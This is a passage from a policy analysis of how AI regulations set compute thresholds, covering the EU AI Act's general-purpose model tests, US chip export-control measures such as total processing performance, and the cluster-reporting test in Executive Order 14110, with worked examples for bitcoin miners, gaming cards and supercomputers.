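|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of internet text | Yes | Probably |
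| Transcribes speech | Yes, text | No, if it does little else |
| Reads text aloud | Yes, speech | No, if it does little else |
| Generates music with lyrics | Yes, sung words | No, if it does little else |
| Generates sound effects | Yes, though the speech is poor | No, if it does little else |
| Increases the resolution of images | Treated as yes | No, if it does little else |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | Treated as yes | No, if it does little else |
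| Plays chess or video games | No | No, if it does little else |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No, if it does little else |

Only the last two of the eight excluded models fail the output test. The other six pass both parts of the indicator but are excluded by a judgement that they perform a narrow set of tasks. Applying the output test also takes judgement. The indicator refers to generating images from text, but the guidelines treat a model that sharpens existing images as meeting it, because it "can generate images". Judgement can also work against a developer, since a model below 10²³ FLOP counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule", and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

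This approach mostly spares scientific users. A conventional simulation involves no training, an AI weather model doesn't meet the output test, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they go on the market. A laboratory that adapts someone else's general-purpose model for chemistry becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

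The 10²⁵ threshold could still catch a supercomputer if its simulations are used to train an AI model. The guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines refer here to data generated by a neural network, but the general rule seems to cover physics simulations too. A laboratory that trained a general-purpose model on the private output of its own simulations might therefore have to add the compute for those simulations to the total. The supercomputer El Capitan performs 10²⁵ FLOP of 64-bit arithmetic in about 64 days. The laboratory could keep the simulations out of the total by publishing the data, because the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible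 data.

The output test also leaves a gap. A model that generated only protein or DNA sequences would fail it and would normally fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, however much compute its training used. The executive order, by contrast, gave such models its lowest training-compute threshold. Each choice fits its purpose, since the American officials were worried about biological weapons and the European definition is about generality. But a drafter who borrowed the European test to protect science would normally also exempt the scientific models that raise the most concern.

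The 10²⁵ threshold applies only to models that already qualify as general-purpose. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may include evidence, such as benchmark scores, that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the extra duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safety measures have made the model harmless, because in its view the underlying risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it.

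The Commission does not appear to have changed the indicator since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave it as 10²³ in late July 2026, and its summary of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect that month, lists no change to the compute thresholds.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler defend training compute only as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* develops this idea into a two-stage procedure. Developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and regulators impose restrictions based only on the results. Without the threshold, every new model would need testing, which the largest companies could afford but many start-ups could not.

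The critics include Sara Hooker, two authors from the law firm Cravath, the AI developer Cohere and the policy writer Dean Ball. Some of their objections are that a threshold covers too many AI models, not that it covers other kinds of computing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that models above the line may get disproportionate scrutiny without posing more risk than models below it. The European right to contest the presumption partly addresses this, although the provider has to make the case and comply in the meantime. The two-stage procedure addresses it better, because the developer of a harmless model only has to complete a set of tests.

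Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Chips get cheaper, so a number that covers only the leading developers today will cover much of the industry within a few years. Events in Europe support this argument. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Transformer suggests raising the number whenever a new generation of models proves safe. Ball argues that a higher threshold would apply only to the largest firms, which already test their models, while smaller ones reached the same capabilities with less compute.

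Other objections are that the threshold can miss models it should cover. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn list several designs that need less compute for the same result. One is Griffin, a Google DeepMind language model that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. Because training compute is proportional to tokens for a model of a given size, a similar saving would cut a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 10²⁵, the European limit. Ball adds that developers can merge existing open models into a better one with very little computing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024, he similarly argued that small, specialised models can be as dangerous as large ones.

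Legislators have addressed parts of this problem. The RAISE Act's distillation clause covers one way of making a capable model with less computing power, and the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced. Transformer suggests also counting other compute, such as what a finished model uses to answer questions, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, though it calls this second option "a bit of a fudge". Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy but the most likely to harm science. The Commission abandoned its draft threshold because non-commercial research models were so common below 10²³ FLOP.

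The critics also worry about incentives. Ball compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks more strictly as they get larger. Banks want to grow anyway, but AI developers already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so, which makes the threshold obsolete. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that some developers will stop training just below the limit and release worse models. That may happen with models near the limit, but if tens of models are about to pass the European one, its duties do little to deter developers who expect to gain from more compute.

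The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Ball would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and Transformer agrees that compute alone should never decide whether a developer may release a model. They disagree about which moment matters. Transformer argues for catching a dangerous capability when it first appears, which it expects to happen in the models with the most compute. Ball is concerned with the following year or two, when others reproduce that capability for much less. A compute threshold is a reasonable tool for catching the capability's first appearance, but a poor one for catching later reproductions.

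None of these critics argues that a limit on training compute catches bitcoin mines, ordinary simulations or games. Their evidence gives drafters good reason to doubt that the compute threshold identifies dangerous AI, but it doesn't cast doubt on using the word "trained" to distinguish AI from other computing.

### Defining AI by capability, developer size or use

A definition based on capability would cover models that can do something dangerous, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon. It would exclude mining and simulation without needing a compute threshold, and it matches the concern more closely than compute does. But nobody can apply it until there is a model to test, so *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats compute as a trigger for evaluation. The AI Act uses both compute and capability, with compute creating a presumption about capability that evidence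 can overturn.

A developer's size is easier to measure. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test alone could also cover mining companies and supermarket chains, so it can only narrow a rule that already refers to AI models. It works well for excluding scientific computing, because universities and national laboratories have little revenue of this kind. But it also exempts a new company that has raised billions from investors and has no sales.

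The RAISE Act also narrows its rule by requiring $100 million in compute costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the cost condition was already stricter than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the price of computing halves, the effective threshold rises to 2.9 × 10²⁶ without any action by the legislature. As prices fall, the cost condition keeps smaller developers from being covered, but it also means that the law gradually stops covering models of a given capability.

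Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre have proposed counting users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Providers would report monthly figures, and a model that reached millions of people could face extra oversight. This would catch a widely used model that was cheap to train, and no miner or weather centre would have to report. It does nothing about a dangerous model before release, which is Transformer's main argument against it. Colorado's 2024 act, SB24-205, instead defined high-risk systems by their role in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical care, regardless of computing power. Such a rule deals with unfair treatment of individuals, but it would not cover a model that helped someone attack a power grid.

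To apply any of these definitions, a government needs a model, a developer or a product to examine. If it wants to intervene earlier, when someone buys the hardware, it can examine only the chip.

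## Setting the threshold on chips

US export controls are the longest-running attempt to separate AI hardware from other hardware by specifications alone. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell chips above a certain performance to China, including many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An exporter often can't tell what a buyer will compute, so the test has to rely mainly on properties of the chip. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its first test (BIS, 2022) after a year, and a bitcoin chip scores very differently under the two versions.

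### The first test: speed and connections

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, and score at least 4,800 for speed. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, scores 4,992.

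The rule's technical notes defined "operation" broadly, to include integer operations, bit manipulation and bitwise logic as well as floating-point arithmetic. A bitcoin hash consists of integer and bitwise operations. Each of the roughly 300 identical chips in an S21 mining machine computes about 670 billion hashes per second. At 4,592 operations per hash, that is about 3,100 trillion operations per second. SHA-256 works on 32-bit words, so multiplying by 32 would give the chip a score of about 98,000, twenty times the cut-off and six times the score of an H100.

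The connection requirement excluded mining chips from the rule. A mining chip receives an 80-byte block header, tries up to 4.3 billion numbers with it and then needs a new header. An S21 chip tries them all in about six milliseconds, so it needs only around 12 kilobytes of new data per second, about one fifty-millionth of the rule's 600 gigabytes per second.

Miners lacked this protection in the lowest tier of the controls, which requires a licence for only a few destinations, such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. That tier used the same wide definition of an operation and covered any chip capable of 8 trillion operations per second, whether or not it had fast connections. Read literally, it included every modern bitcoin ASIC.

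One company complained that the term "bitwise operations" in the definition could describe any kind of data processing, including a network router's work. Another wrote that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied to the first that it had never intended to control telecommunications equipment, and agreed with the second that the measure was ambiguous.

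The connection requirement had a different weakness, which was that manufacturers could easily design around it. Nvidia made a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but connections of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. BIS concluded that some chips not covered by the rule were nearly as good for training AI models as covered chips. In October 2023 it dropped the connection requirement, which had protected miners and gamers.

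### Total processing performance and performance density

The replacement score is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), a step that AI models repeat in their matrix calculations. The formula doubles this figure because the industry customarily counts the multiplication and the addition separately. An exporter can therefore usually take the speed on a chip's data sheet and multiply it by the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

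Other instructions stop exporters from choosing a convenient figure. The speed is the theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes is the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the format with the highest TPP. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. Many AI chips can skip multiplications by zero, which doubles their advertised speed on suitable data, but the rule uses the speed without this shortcut.

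The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area. BIS added this measure because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. An A100, for example, has an area of about 826 square millimetres and a performance density of 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but three of them would do the work of the original. Their density would still be 6.0, and the rule therefore covers them:

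| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The rule covers a chip that meets the conditions in any one row. Cutting the A100 into four would still avoid the rule, since each piece would score 1,248, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

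Manufacturers can also avoid the density limits by putting less performance on a large chip. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule, has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, giving a density of 2.9. It falls just short of the lower tier on both measures, because its TPP is under 2,400 and its density is under 3.2. The US government placed the H20 under export controls in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia directly, because of the chip's memory and connection speeds.

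### Why a bitcoin chip scores zero

Because SHA-256 involves no multiplications, a chip that computes nothing else has no multiply-accumulate units. Its MacTOPS, TPP and performance density are all zero, however many hashes it computes. The S21 chip's score therefore falls from about 98,000 under the 2022 definition to zero. The rule's technical notes do not mention mining, and BIS apparently changed the formula to make it clearer, without considering miners. It made the same change to the lowest tier, where 8 trillion operations per second now refers to multiplications and additions, so that tier no longer covers bitcoin ASICs either.

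An ASIC is controlled only if it reaches one of the rule's cut-offs. Some do, since several companies build ASICs for AI. A note to the rule could mislead a miner because it lists ASICs among the types of chip covered, but the list only names forms that a controlled chip might take.

TPP in effect counts multiplications in any number format, weighted by the numbers' bit length, so it exempts bitcoin miners without the loophole in a FLOP limit. A chip that ran AI models without multiplying would escape a TPP limit. Researchers have trained language models whose parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, which turns most multiplications into additions and subtractions. But the leading developers still buy chips for their multiplication speed.

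The exemption applies to the chip rather than to mining. A GPU that mines a smaller cryptocurrency all day still has its full TPP score, because TPP measures what a chip could do.

### The foundry rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) added a test for chip factories, which a mining chip does not pass automatically. Most chip designers own no factory. A foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, makes their chips, and often another company packages and tests them. BIS had found that some customers, including shell companies, misstated what their chips could do. A foundry can't easily check, because its contracts may forbid it to analyse the design file, and the chip's performance is hard to determine from the file anyway.

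From 2023, BIS required foundries to investigate orders from countries of concern for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, so the 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip belongs to the higher tier and is meant for data centres.

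Bitcoin ASICs are squarely within this definition, because the newest processes give the most hashes per unit of energy. The presumption applies even though a mining chip's TPP is zero, and the customer's word is not enough to overcome it. The foundry has three ways out:

| Who vouches for the chip | What they must confirm |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density below the higher tier |
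| The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the package |
| A packaging company on the approved list | Fewer than 30 billion transistors in the package |

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

A mining chip has far fewer transistors than the rule's limit of 30 billion. The rule lets a foundry estimate the number by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. If a mining chip measures 25 square millimetres and the process fits 150 million transistors in each, the estimate is 3.75 billion, an eighth of the limit. The count covers only the transistors inside one package, so it doesn't matter that a mining machine holds hundreds of chips.

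How much trouble the rule causes a designer depends on where it is based. Block, an American payments company that also designs mining chips, is one of the 33 designers on the first approved list, so its own data sheet is enough. BIS does not explain why it chose each company. A designer with its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of the allied countries that BIS lists can be "authorised" without prior approval, but its foundry must report on it to BIS every quarter, with a form about the customer and the quantities sold. Singapore, where some makers of mining machines have their headquarters, is not on those country lists, so a designer there must apply for approval or rely on the transistor count.

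China is under a US arms embargo, so Chinese companies such as Bitmain cannot be approved or authorised. They can still use the transistor count, because the second and third routes do not depend on who designed the chip. But if a Chinese designer has its chips packaged in mainland China by a company that isn't on the approved list, the foundry cannot overcome the presumption and must treat even a chip with a TPP of zero as a restricted AI processor.

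The rule therefore restricts a mining company's choice of packaging firm and adds paperwork, but it does not stop foundries from making mining chips. BIS expected only 375 extra licence applications a year across all types of chip. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a dealer who exports finished mining machines can ignore it.

The rule is designed better than it is worded. According to the explanation BIS published with it, a foundry must presume a chip is controlled if its package exceeds the transistor limit. One paragraph of the legal text reverses this and applies the presumption to packages "below 30 billion transistors". Read alone, that paragraph would catch the smallest chips, including every mining chip, and clear the largest. The paragraphs on the three routes contradict it, so a sensible reader would follow those. The text also sets a higher transistor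 limit for 2027 and another for "2029 or thereafter", but none for 2028.

Designers' automatic authorised status is still provisional. They were originally going to lose it in April 2026 unless they had applied for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer that has applied remains authorised for only 180 days from its application.

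### The bitcoin miners held at US ports

In autumn 2024, while BIS was preparing the foundry rule, US Customs and Border Protection began detaining shipments of Bitmain's Antminer bitcoin mining machines, mostly recent models. Taras Kulyk, the head of the equipment broker Synteq Digital, told Reuters in March 2025 that customs officers had detained as many as 10,000 machines at various ports.

The letters to importers cited the rules on radio-frequency devices, which the Federal Communications Commission enforces to stop electronic equipment from interfering with radio signals. Those rules apply to nearly all digital electronics, and Kulyk called the concern unfounded. The stated legal ground had nothing to do with computing power, so the letters do not show AI controls catching miners by mistake.

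The connection with AI comes from press reports about Sophgo, a Chinese AI chip designer co-founded by Micree Zhan, who also co-founded Bitmain. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a chip it had made for the company was found in a Huawei AI processor. US rules bar Huawei from buying such chips. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. Reports in the mining press suggested that customs officers were looking for Sophgo components in the Antminers, but the government did not publicly confirm this.

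In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on its Entity List, which names companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. The listing could not have been the legal basis for the detentions, which had begun months earlier. The list also does not by itself prohibit Americans from importing a machine that contains a listed company's chip, because it governs exports to those companies and sales in which they take part.

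Customs began releasing the machines in early 2025. Kulyk said in March that it had released thousands, but Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor said that most of the shipments were still being held. The episode is weak evidence about computing-power rules, because no such rule was applied. But it suggests that exempting mining chips from a threshold won't protect miners from all the effects of AI policy when the same people and factories supply both industries.

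### Gaming cards

Gaming cards are much harder to exempt than mining chips, because they contain the same kind of multiplication circuits as AI chips. Nvidia's GeForce cards use these circuits to sharpen images and generate extra frames. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card when BIS rewrote the test, performs about 661 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 661 × 8 ≈ 5,280, about 10% above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but that figure relies on skipping zeros. The card's ordinary 32-bit graphics arithmetic runs at about 83 trillion FLOP/s, which alone would give a TPP of about 2,640, so the card exceeds the limit only because of its AI circuits.

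The 2022 test had spared the RTX 4090 because the card exchanges data with the rest of the computer at only about 64 gigabytes per second. Without the connection requirement, BIS needed another way to protect gamers, and it chose to exclude chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. The table applies the rule to five cards from the same generation, using Nvidia's published speeds and chip areas:

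| Card | TPP | Performance density | If sold for data centres | As a gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | 970 | 6.1 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| RTX 4070 | 1,860 | 6.3 | Higher tier | Excluded |
| RTX 4080 | 3,120 | 8.2 | Higher tier | Excluded |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,710 | 7.7 | Higher tier | Excluded |
| RTX 4090 | 5,280 | 8.7 | Higher tier | Controlled, with an exception |

Without the exclusion, the density limit would catch even the RTX 4070, a mid-range card. BIS set the limit to catch small chips that are fast for their size, and gaming chips fit that description.

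The exclusion depends on how a company designs and sells its product, which is harder to verify than a chip's speed. BIS acknowledged this in 2023 by asking the public how to define such chips more precisely. To use the exception for faster gaming chips, an exporter must now send BIS a data sheet or other document showing what the chip is designed for and how the manufacturer markets it. This may work well for a company like Nvidia, which sells separate lines for games and data centres, but it doesn't stop a data centre from buying gaming cards.

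BIS answered comments on 78 topics in 2023, none of them about gaming. In the closest, a commenter warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it restricted sales of consumer technology worldwide, and BIS replied that it would review the controls regularly. Another commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian products that contain a single restricted chip. BIS refused, because buyers could then obtain restricted chips inside other equipment. A single controlled gaming card therefore makes the whole computer controlled, while an excluded card does not.

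Chips like the RTX 4090 instead got a licence exception, which BIS described as being for "Consumer-Grade ICs [integrated circuits] with AI Capabilities". An exporter to China notifies BIS before the first shipment, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year, each taking the exporter about 19 minutes. The exception does not cover sales to military users. Exporters can use the same procedure for data-centre chips in the lower tier.

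The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later moved sales that already needed no notification out of this exception and into a separate one. These include most sales to countries that are covered by the controls but not under a US arms embargo. BIS also clarified that one notification can cover several shipments of the same product to the same customer, up to the quantity and value stated in the notification. If an exporter does need a licence for a gaming card, BIS considers the application case by case, whereas it normally refuses licences to send higher-tier data-centre chips to China.

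### Cards made for China and the limits in 2026

Nvidia did not rely on the exception for long. In October 2023 it told investors that the new rule affected the RTX 4090, and in December it announced the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market. The new card has 11% fewer processing cores, and its TPP of about 4,710 is 2% below the limit. As a gaming card below the limit, it is excluded from the rule entirely.

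The next version came closer to limiting AI performance without hurting gamers. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. Nvidia's version for China, the RTX 5090 D, has the same number of graphics cores but slower AI circuits, and scores about 4,750. This cut the card's AI speed by almost 30% but took away little of its graphics performance. In August 2025, after Washington had begun to restrict some chips by memory speed, Nvidia replaced the 5090 D with a version that has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a slower connection to that memory.

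These cards show that manufacturers can keep selling to gamers under a chip threshold by redesigning their fastest products. They also show that a threshold may achieve little when a product just below it is almost as good as one just above. Eight RTX 4090 D cards have a combined TPP of about 37,700, more than two H100s, although the slow connections between the cards make them much less effective for training a large model.

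The cut-offs of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600 date from October 2023. BIS restated them in January 2025, and its April 2026 amendment to the foundry rule changed only the date for designers. Licensing policy has changed more. In January 2025, BIS extended the higher tier's licence requirement worldwide, but in May it announced that it would withdraw that rule. In January 2026, it began to consider licences for China case by case for data-centre chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200. A seller still needs a licence to export a chip with a TPP of 5,000 to China, but is now more likely to get one.

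### Scientific chips

The export rules offer scientists much less protection than miners or gamers, partly on purpose. BIS designed the controls to limit China's supercomputers as well as its AI, because supercomputers help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS has a separate rule for chips and other parts that go into a supercomputer, which it defines by the speed and size of the whole machine.

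TPP does not distinguish scientific computing from AI. It multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations, so a chip that did only 64-bit arithmetic would reach 4,800 at 75 trillion FLOP/s. Most chips in new supercomputers also handle shorter numbers, and a chip's TPP is its highest score in any format, so they qualify as AI chips even if a laboratory runs only 64-bit simulations on them. The main relief for science concerns instruments. BIS told one commenter that it does not classify a DNA-sequencing machine as a computer, whatever chips it contains. A drafter who wants to spare scientific computing should therefore add an exemption if they copy the TPP limits.

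BIS has also considered a different kind of exemption. In 2023 it asked for proposals for chips that could not be used in large numbers to train advanced AI models. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but could send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second outside the group. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a tamper-proof secret key. Gamers would not notice the limit, and laboratories could still run simulations that fit on 256 chips. Such an exemption would bring back the idea behind the original connection requirement, but would apply the limit to the group of chips rather than to each one.

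## Setting the threshold on computing clusters

A chip limit rates each chip separately, no matter how many the buyer owns. A cluster limit adds up the computing power of all the machines at a site and applies regardless of what they compute. The best-known example is in Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement covered all individuals and organisations, including those that had nothing to do with AI.

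### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

A cluster had to meet four conditions:

- Its machines were in a single data centre.
- A data-centre network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of other machines joined them.
- It had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.
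- That capacity was "for training AI".

In the order, the words "for training AI" follow "theoretical maximum computing capacity", which is a property of the hardware, so they more naturally refer to the speed the machines would reach if someone used them to train AI. On that reading, a simulation machine made of GPUs counts in full, while a bitcoin ASIC has a capacity of zero because it cannot train a neural network. The words could also refer to what the owner does with the cluster, in which case a laboratory that ran only simulations would be exempt.

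The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report a foreign customer's training run if the model needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the cluster met the same test. The example AI cluster of 50,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, but its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, half the cluster limit. If the cloud company counted 16-bit operations, it would not have had to report that run.

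### Why network speed excludes a bitcoin mine

Mining machines need to exchange almost no data with one another, because each guess is independent of the rest. Most miners belong to a pool, a group that shares the rewards. If the pool sends each machine a new two-kilobyte job every 30 seconds, the machine receives about 500 bits per second. The 10,000 machines in the example would together receive about 5 megabits per second, roughly as much as one high-definition video stream. Manufacturers therefore fit mining machines with cheap network sockets. The Antminer S21's socket runs at up to 100 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed in the order.

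Servers that train an AI model together must constantly exchange data. In a common arrangement, each server holds a copy of the model and processes different pieces of text. After each piece, every server calculates a correction for every parameter, and the servers must average their corrections before any of them can continue. If the model has 70 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. In the usual method of averaging, each server sends about twice that, or 280 gigabytes.

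| Network speed per server | Time to send 280 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 3,200 Gbit/s (eight 400 Gbit/s links, as in a typical H100 server) | 0.7 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s (the order's figure) | 22 seconds |
| 0.1 Gbit/s (a mining machine's socket) | 6.2 hours |

A large training run involves hundreds of thousands of these exchanges, and 100,000 of them would take about 70 years through a mining machine's socket.

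Epoch AI makes a similar distinction in its database of GPU clusters, where "AI supercomputer" means a cluster whose chips have high-bandwidth links. But fast links don't prove that a site does AI, because simulations need them too. Each processor typically simulates one part of the atmosphere or a wing, and must keep exchanging results with the processors simulating neighbouring parts. The condition can also miss AI sites, because many trained models can each run on a single server. A site that only runs models to answer users' questions could therefore work with slow links between its servers.

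The order's wording also left open whether to measure the speed of each connection or their combined speed. The mine's 10,000 sockets have a combined speed of 1,000 Gbit/s, ten times the order's figure. "Networking of over 100 Gbit/s" most likely refers to each connection, but a drafter who relies on networking to exclude miners should state that explicitly.

### The three example sites under the test

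In the table, El Capitan stands in for the example science supercomputer. Its 44,544 processors come from AMD, which publishes their top speeds. The figures "with sparsity" are the doubled speeds chips can reach by skipping multiplications by zero.

| Condition | Bitcoin mine | El Capitan | AI cluster of 50,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Links over 100 Gbit/s | No (0.1) | Yes (200) | Yes (400) |
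| 10²⁰ operations per second | Yes (9.2 × 10²¹) | No in 8-bit (8.7 × 10¹⁹), yes with sparsity (1.7 × 10²⁰) | No in 8-bit (9.9 × 10¹⁹), yes with sparsity (2.0 × 10²⁰) |
| Capacity for training AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covered? | No | Only if sparsity counts | Only if sparsity counts |

The mine exceeds the speed figure 92 times over, but it fails the networking condition and has no capacity for training AI. Either would exclude it. A fleet of gaming computers in people's homes fails the first two conditions.

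El Capitan and the AI cluster get the same result, so the test does not separate science from AI. In the 64-bit arithmetic that many simulations use, El Capitan is far below the limit. But the order's limit applied to the theoretical maximum for training AI, and AI developers can train with 8-bit numbers. The order did not mention sparsity, so a total with or without it was defensible. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists a related limitation of its own data, that theoretical performance does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training.

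Raising the limit to spare laboratories would not work for long. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy and Nvidia announced plans for Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Even in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, Solstice would exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The limit was already high for its purpose. To find a cluster limit that matches a training threshold, a drafter can divide the threshold by the length of the longest training run they expect. A cluster that takes 100 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% of its top speed needs a top speed of about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A limit at that level would catch the AI cluster, but also El Capitan, which reaches 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Choosing a different number wouldn't remove this conflict, because the two machines have similar hardware.

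### The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024

BIS published a proposed rule to carry out these duties in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. American companies and individuals would have notified BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and of any qualifying cluster they acquired or developed, or planned to within six months. BIS changed the cluster test in several ways:

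| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations |

With sparsity excluded, El Capitan and the AI cluster would both have fallen just below the limit. The AI cluster would have needed only about 500 more H100s to exceed it in 8-bit arithmetic.

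BIS did not explain why it raised the network figure, and the increase made the wording about links more important. Each server in El Capitan has four links of 200 Gbit/s, so a single link falls below the new figure but the server's total of 800 Gbit/s exceeds it. A supercomputer with the same network and faster processors would therefore have been exempt if BIS measured single links, but covered if it added up the links on each server. An H100 server exceeds the figure by either measure.

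The proposal contained no exemption for science. BIS defined "company" to include academic institutions and research centres, though it expected that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. After a notification, BIS would have sent questions on four topics, three about dual-use foundation models and the fourth about those models or other national security risks, with answers due within 30 days. A laboratory that had a qualifying cluster but had trained no such model could have answered most of the questions in a sentence. This light burden is one reason to accept some over-inclusion in a reporting rule that would be unacceptable in a ban.

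Several public comments would have changed the rule's scope. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a separate set of questions about clusters, covering their chips, connections and electricity use. It also wanted operators to estimate the share of computing that went to non-AI tasks. The rule would still have covered a supercomputing centre, but BIS would have known that it mostly ran simulations. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry's (2024) comment for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, proposed a registry of large groups of advanced chips. The registry would have used the order's original test, which required a single data centre and 100 Gbit/s networking.

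Industry groups asked for clearer limits. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, found the definition of "training" unclear and asked BIS to list the kinds of activity that did not need reporting. The list could have named simulation and mining, but CCIA did not suggest any entries. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether owners had to keep reporting a cluster they had already declared. None of the three groups mentioned mining or scientific computing, which fits BIS's expectation that the rule would affect only large technology companies.

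The Center for Data Innovation (2024) preferred thresholds based on performance rather than compute, because capable models may need less of it. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported using compute as an interim measure that would change over time. Performance thresholds are hard to apply to a cluster, since an empty data centre has no model to test.

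In January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order that the proposal was meant to carry out. The cluster test's ambiguities were therefore never settled through enforcement.

### Training spread across distant sites

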